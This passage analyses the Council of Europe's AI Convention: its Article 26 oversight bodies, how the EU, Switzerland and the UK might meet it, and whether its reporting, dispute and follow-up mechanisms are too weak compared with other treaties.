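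The final Article 26 has no such sentence, and the Explanatory Report says only that the powers must be sufficient. The drafters had settled the wording before the committee made its proposal, so the omission is weak evidence of what they meant by "necessary", though a government could cite it to argue that investigative powers are optional. A body cannot oversee compliance if agencies may refuse to tell it what they are doing, so some reliable way to obtain information must be necessary. The power to impose fines or switch off a system is harder to read into the article.

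The committee also proposed a new article inviting national parliaments to take part in reviewing how governments carry out the Convention. That article is missing from the final text too. Parliaments can still question ministers, but the Convention gives them no specific role.

### Four kinds of body

Article 26 allows "one or more" mechanisms, so a Party's oversight bodies must together meet the article's requirements. Four common arrangements show where gaps might be.

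**An AI office inside a ministry** could qualify as an independent oversight body if the minister cannot direct its inquiries and it can publish its findings. It would find it harder to oversee its own ministry, especially if the same staff promote AI or buy AI systems. The Explanatory Report requires oversight bodies to be distant from the actors they oversee, so another body should examine that ministry.

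A data protection authority that oversees only the use of personal data could be one of a Party's oversight mechanisms, but its remit is too narrow for it to be the only one. Such an authority is often independent and experienced in investigating public bodies. However, a city might use AI to decide which districts get more building inspections without processing anyone's personal data, and the system could still disadvantage minority neighbourhoods. The Convention also protects democratic processes, which may suffer without any breach of data protection law.

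**Sector regulators with no overall supervisor.** Article 26 provides for Parties that have several oversight bodies and does not require a lead authority. Regulators tend to exist for sectors such as banking and medicine, but AI in welfare or immigration offices may have no regulator. Some of the Convention's duties also belong to no sector, such as the duty in Article 16(4) to assess whether the country needs to ban certain uses of AI. A Party relying on this model should be able to name a body responsible for each obligation, because co-operation among regulators will not cover an obligation that none of them holds.

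A human rights institution may have the independence and broad mandate that the other bodies lack, but it does not have the necessary powers if it has to rely on what agencies volunteer. The government could change the law to give it investigative powers, or pair it with a regulator that can demand documents. Pairing would require the regulator to share what it found, and Article 26(4) supports this only weakly because its duty to promote co-operation is qualified.

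### The EU's authorities

The EU intends to rely on institutions created or used by its AI Act. The European Commission called the Convention's oversight system "fully consistent" with the Act's.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires every member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks AI systems against the Act and can order corrective action or withdrawal. It must act independently and impartially and have adequate money and staff. For high-risk systems used in areas such as policing, migration and the courts, the authority must be a data protection authority or a body that meets equivalent conditions of independence. This is stricter than the Explanatory Report's standard. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority, oversees AI systems used by EU institutions, except the Court of Justice when it acts as a court.

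Article 77 of the Act lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documentation that the Act requires for many high-risk systems. If the documentation is not enough to show whether someone has breached fundamental rights law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed routing their requests for documents through the market surveillance authorities. Under either arrangement, Article 77 does not give these bodies the power to take a system off the market.

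These powers depend on governments setting up the authorities. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name them, and many missed the deadline. An authority that exists only in legislation, or that has no specialists, would not meet the Convention's requirement for expertise and resources. The EU, as the Party to the Convention, would be responsible for that failure once the Convention is in force.

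Market surveillance authorities check whether companies and public bodies comply with the AI Act, but not whether the Act itself meets the Convention's requirements. Most of the Act's detailed duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk, so a public authority's use of a system outside that category could still raise a question under the Convention. This matters mainly if overseers have to notice missing measures as well as apply the ones each Party has chosen. Paragraph 1 of Article 26 suggests that they do, in which case the EU needs someone to examine its legislation.

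The Commission has offered to do this itself, saying in its proposal that it "will ensure monitoring and implementation of the Convention" at Union level. It is well placed to monitor member states, because it can take them to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking EU law. It is much less suited to overseeing the EU's own compliance, because it drafted the AI Act and represents the EU at the Conference of the Parties. Its AI Office, which supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, is also part of a Commission department. The Explanatory Report would allow this kind of embedded office, but the office would still lack distance from the Commission when judging whether the Commission had done enough. The EU could meet Article 26 more securely by giving that task to an independent body, such as the European Data Protection Supervisor, with a mandate extending beyond personal data and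 individual AI systems.

### Switzerland and the United Kingdom

When the Swiss government decided to ratify the Convention, it said the necessary legislation would cover supervision as well as transparency, data protection and non-discrimination. It preferred sector-specific rules where possible. The federal data protection commissioner, who supervises federal bodies and private companies, could be part of the oversight system. But the cantons run most policing and have their own data protection authorities, so Switzerland will need to decide which bodies oversee cantonal AI systems and how those bodies work with federal ones. The coming consultation on the legislation should show whether the government intends to create a new body.

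The United Kingdom's 2023 white paper on AI relied on existing regulators instead of creating a single AI regulator. Several have useful powers. The Information Commissioner can investigate the use of personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate suspected discrimination. But the white paper left monitoring of the whole framework to central government, whose departments also buy and use AI. To satisfy Article 26, the United Kingdom would have to show that its regulators together cover all the Convention's obligations, or give the central monitoring team enough independence to criticise other departments and its own.

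## Whether the follow-up is too weak

Whether Chapter VII is too weak depends partly on whether one expects it to provide follow-up, monitoring or enforcement. *Follow-up* is any arrangement for the Parties to keep meeting and exchanging information about a treaty. *Monitoring* goes further, in that somebody checks what a particular government has done against what the treaty requires. *Enforcement* attaches a consequence to a breach, such as a binding judgment or a penalty.

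The Convention guarantees follow-up and permits monitoring, but provides almost no enforcement. Ævarsdóttir, the Parliamentary Assembly's rapporteur, would have preferred Article 23 to give the Conference of the Parties an explicit power to review implementation, but she thought the Conference's powers to identify problems and make recommendations were a sufficient legal basis for reviewing state reports.

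The case that this is not enough rests on four claims:

1. Governments report on themselves to other governments, and no independent expert body checks what they write.
2. Nobody can issue a binding ruling on a breach, and individuals cannot complain under the Convention.
3. The duties are so flexible that a report would rarely reveal a breach.
4. Treaties followed up in this way change little.

### Governments checking governments

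ENNHRI, the network of national human rights institutions, wanted stronger independent oversight in Strasbourg as well as within each country. Other Council of Europe treaties show what such oversight might have looked like.

| Treaty | Who reviews | Main information | Are findings public? | Who acts on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul Convention, on violence against women | Independent experts (GREVIO) | State reports, outside groups, country visits | Yes, with the state's comments | A committee of the Parties may make recommendations |
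| Anti-trafficking convention | Independent experts (GRETA) | Questionnaires, outside groups, country visits | Yes, with the state's comments | A committee of the Parties may make recommendations |
| Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities | Independent experts, advising the Committee of Ministers | State reports, outside groups, country visits | Yes | The Committee of Ministers adopts conclusions |
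| Budapest Convention, on cybercrime | Government representatives (T-CY) | Questionnaires | Yes | The same committee makes recommendations |
| Convention 108+, on data protection | Representatives of the Parties | Information from the Party under evaluation | Left to the committee's rules | The same committee recommends measures |
| AI Convention | Government representatives | State reports | Not settled | The Conference may make recommendations |

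On 4 September 2026 GREVIO published its first full evaluation of Ukraine, according to the Council of Europe's *Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine has signed the AI Convention, but under Article 24 the only required account of its AI measures would be the government's own, rather than one by an outside body.

The minorities convention is the most difficult comparison for defenders of Chapter VII. Like the AI Convention, it is a framework convention, but its text provides for an expert advisory committee. Being a framework convention therefore does not explain why the AI Convention has no such committee.

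The best reply is the example of the Budapest Convention, which gave its Parties little more than a duty to consult one another. As Ævarsdóttir points out, the Parties used this duty to create a committee, the T-CY, and wrote a power to assess implementation into its rules of procedure. The committee sends governments questionnaires on particular provisions and compiles the answers into assessment reports. The Conference of the Parties could do the same without amending the AI Convention.

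Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director, made a similar argument after the negotiations. He had pushed for a stronger treaty, but he credited the committees under the cybercrime and data protection conventions with turning those texts into global benchmarks. The cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention, had 76 Parties by 2025 (Rotenberg, 2025, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). That is good evidence that a treaty with government reviewers can attract states, but not that the reviews changed what those states did.

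Governments also have different reasons to care about one another's performance under the two treaties. A police force investigating a fraud may need evidence from a server abroad, so it suffers directly if another Party has poor cybercrime procedures. But if a Party lets its welfare agency use a discriminatory algorithm, the victims are mostly its own residents. Other governments lose little by staying silent, and they may lose goodwill if they criticise that Party.

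Peer review can still be demanding. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, officials from two countries lead the examination of a third, visit it and question people outside government. The country under review cannot veto the published report. Governments have a material interest here too, because they do not want foreign competitors to win contracts through bribes. But the procedure shows that government officials can review another government without that government controlling the review.

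The Conference could adopt something similar, with public hearings and outside experts to read the reports, but only by consensus. A draft EU decision reproduced by EU Monitor would have the Council of the European Union set the EU's position on the rules, so national ministers would help decide how closely anyone examines the EU's report.

### Disputes and complaints

Suppose Norway and Canada were both Parties, and Norway believed that Canada had failed to address the risks from private companies. Article 29 would require the two to seek a settlement "through negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice". The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report refers to the methods in Article 33 of the United Nations Charter, which include mediation, arbitration and going to court. Canada could not refuse to talk at all, but any such procedure would need both governments' agreement. Canada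 could therefore decline arbitration, and the Convention would give Norway no right to take the case to the International Court of Justice.

The Conference's recommendations would not settle the matter either, because they are not binding. A Canadian harmed by an AI system also could not bring her own complaint to the Conference.

These limits are real but fairly common. The Budapest Convention's disputes article also depends on agreement between the Parties concerned. None of the five treaties compared above lets an individual bring a complaint to its reviewing body, and GREVIO and GRETA cannot issue binding judgments. If those two bodies are successful, their influence must come from independent investigation and publicity. The AI Convention's lack of an expert body is therefore a more distinctive weakness than Article 29.

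People in the Council of Europe's 46 member states can also bring complaints against those states to the European Court of Human Rights under a separate treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court's judgments are binding, and it has already dealt with AI. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), Moscow police had used facial recognition to identify and arrest a man after a peaceful solo protest, and the Court found violations of his rights to private life and free expression.

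The Court can also examine surveillance for national security, which governments may exclude from the AI Convention. Ævarsdóttir stressed that under the human rights convention, any such surveillance must have a legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate.

The AI Convention may in turn influence the Court. As Stoyanova notes, the judges regularly use other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the human rights convention. They have done so even where the state before them had not ratified the other treaty. A judgment could therefore make a principle such as transparency binding, although the Conference could only recommend it.

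But the Court cannot replace monitoring. It needs an applicant who claims to be a victim and has normally tried the domestic courts first. The Court also does not enforce the AI Convention itself, so it could not order a government to set up an oversight mechanism just because Article 26 requires one.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has no jurisdiction over Canada, Japan or the United States. Canadians can complain to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, whose findings are not binding in the way a court judgment is, but Japan and the United States have not accepted that procedure. The EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, although all its member states have. Ævarsdóttir saw the AI Convention's global reach as a large part of its value. Weak follow-up matters most outside Europe, where the Strasbourg court offers no protection.

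### Duties that are hard to breach

A reviewer needs a standard to apply. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that the draft convention's "very high level of generality" would lead countries to apply it differently and so undermine legal certainty. After adoption, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, published *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate*, which describes the language on states' obligations as imprecise and questions whether anyone could enforce them.

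Article 16(4) supports the critics because it only requires a Party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that the Party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that allowed live facial recognition on every high street could report that it had considered a ban and decided against one. Unless its assessment was a sham, the other Parties would struggle to identify a breach of Article 16(4).

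The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights asked for clear criteria for identifying and banning unacceptable risks. Ævarsdóttir proposed requiring each Party to create mechanisms for bans, moratoriums or limits, but the final text includes neither the criteria nor this requirement.

Article 15(2) is similarly loose. Parties must "seek to ensure, as appropriate for the context", that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and not a human. The Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, wanted to replace "seek to ensure" with "ensure". Under that wording, a country where many chatbots were not disclosed as AI would have had much more to explain.

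Other duties are firmer, such as those on complaints in Article 14 and on documenting risks in Article 16. A report that described a system with no complaints route, or risk rules that required no written records, would show a clear breach. The charge of vagueness is therefore right about only parts of the Convention.

Stoyanova offers a more general defence. She concludes from the published drafts that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, but argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weak. The Convention requires AI activities to be consistent with human rights law, which can supply the missing detail. For example, a general duty to protect privacy becomes more demanding when read alongside the case law on surveillance.

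This argument is persuasive when a court interprets the wording, but less reassuring when the interpreters are government delegates, who would be defining duties that also bind their own governments. An expert committee could develop a more precise standard by examining one country after another, so vague wording does more damage without such a committee.

Defenders can reply that a stricter treaty would have attracted fewer states. According to Stoyanova, the feasibility study that preceded the negotiations gave three reasons for choosing a framework convention: detailed AI rules might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid regulation might obstruct innovation. *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* (Wahl, 2025) reported that 16 countries and the EU had signed by September 2025, and that five of those countries were from outside the Council of Europe.

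The flexible terms made room for states outside Europe, but the gain is incomplete. As of October 2026, none of the five outside states had ratified, and the four most recent signatories were all Council of Europe members. The US State Department, in a passage that Rotenberg quotes, described the treaty as a baseline for "rights-respecting AI activities by governments". That description leaves out private companies, whose treatment was the main concession in the negotiations.

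In January 2024 campaigners proposed an alternative to Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State. If parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, they argued, the United States should seek an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards. Such an exception would have kept the stricter text for everyone else, and a report could then have revealed breaches more easily. It is impossible to know whether the United States would have signed on those terms.

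The bargaining took place in private, which is part of the difficulty. Civil society organisations had lost access to the drafting group by January 2023. Four of them, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), protested in a statement reproduced in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). CAIDP is now one of CDNET's observers, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026).

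### Whether reporting changes conduct

Even a detailed report may change nothing. The classic sceptical study, Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), used data on 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas of human rights. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better practices than those that had not, but when Hathaway controlled for other factors, ratification was sometimes associated with worse practices than expected. She suggested that governments may ratify partly to gain approval, which can relieve pressure for real change when monitoring is weak.

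Hathaway studied ratification, though, and a government can ratify a treaty and then neglect its reports. Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons studied reporting itself in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019). Using original data on state reports to the United Nations Committee against Torture, they found that taking part in reporting was associated with less pervasive torture. They also found that it prompted reports from civil society, press coverage and legislative activity. The association calls for some caution because governments that report diligently may already be more willing to improve, and statistical controls can only partly remove that problem.

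In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), Creamer and Simmons documented four ways in which reporting could lead to improvements, across several treaties. They carry over to the AI Convention to different degrees:

- **Learning and capacity building** carries over best. To write a report, a ministry has to find out what other departments are doing and may discover that nobody is responsible for, say, AI in prisons.
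- Officials may also come to take a treaty's standards more seriously through repeated contact with the people who apply them ("elite socialisation"). Meetings of the Conference could have some of this effect, but delegates may be gentler with one another than independent experts would be.
- **Domestic mobilisation** depends on campaigners, journalists and opposition politicians being able to use the review. If a government keeps its report confidential, they have little to work with.
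- The last route is the development of law, as reviewers build up interpretations that courts and legislators can use. The Conference could contribute through its recommendations if the Parties agree on any of substance.

In the United Nations system, committees of independent experts question governments in public and publish their conclusions. Evidence from that system is therefore a good argument for adding publication and outside scrutiny to Article 24, but it does not show that a report sent only to other governments would work.

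Even expert review often has modest results. In *The domestic effectiveness of international human rights monitoring in established democracies* (2015), Jasper Krommendijk found that United Nations committees' recommendations to the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland were largely ineffective, and that domestic actors had usually taken up those that did have an effect. Many of the AI Convention's likely Parties are also established democracies, so their reports may have more effect through parliament and the press than through diplomats.

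The Council of Europe's record is mixed too. Its internal evaluators reviewed the work of the Commissioner for Human Rights from 2017 to 2023 and found the institution credible and influential, but found limited evidence of changes to laws and institutions. The summary, published on the same page as the Council of Europe's *Evaluation synthesis 2024-2025* (2026), adds that future Commissioners should systematically track whether governments carry out recommendations. A separate evaluation of the European Social Charter, a treaty on social and economic rights, found that it had helped advance those rights but that complex monitoring procedures had made it less effective. The AI Conference should therefore keep its process simple and ask in each new report what happened to the previous recommendations.

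The same evaluators are now examining the organisation's work on AI. They advertised for outside experts in June 2025, and the committee then responsible for the Convention heard about the project that November, according to its meeting report. The evaluation covers the Convention, the HUDERIA risk-assessment method, non-binding standards and training. In early November 2026 the Council of Europe still listed it as ongoing. Once published, it may show whether governments find the Convention and HUDERIA useful, but it cannot measure the effect of state reports that do not yet exist.

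### Parliaments and protocols

The Parliamentary Assembly's legal affairs committee thought reporting could partly make up for the looser rules on private companies. It hoped that reports and peer pressure would lead governments to do more over time, and it wanted the Conference to carry out "a proper review" of how each Party handled the private sector. It also proposed an article on parliamentary involvement that would have invited the Assembly and national parliaments to follow how governments carried out the Convention, but the proposal failed.

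The AI proposal was modelled on Article 70 of the Istanbul Convention, which also requires governments to send GREVIO's reports to their national parliaments. The proposal had no such requirement because there would be no expert reports to send. It would still have given members of parliament a recognised place in the process, and Krommendijk's findings suggest that this could have mattered.

Much of this is still possible without the article. A parliament can approve ratification on condition that ministers publish each Article 24 report and answer questions on it. The Assembly can hold its own debates, and the Conference can invite Assembly members to hearings. None of these steps requires every Party to agree, except where the Conference's own rules have to provide for them.

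Larger changes would need a new legal instrument. Amendments under Article 28 take effect only after every Party has accepted them. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, they are meant mainly for minor procedural and technical changes, while major changes could be made through amending protocols. An optional additional protocol would be a better way to create an expert committee, because it could bind the Parties that wanted the committee and leave the others under the existing system.

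The European Social Charter offers a precedent. It opened for signature in 1961, and a 1995 protocol allowed trade unions and certain other organisations to bring collective complaints. Fewer than half of the Charter's Parties have accepted that procedure. A similar protocol on AI could give Norway or Switzerland stronger monitoring without waiting for Japan or the United States, but the governments most in need of scrutiny could stay out.
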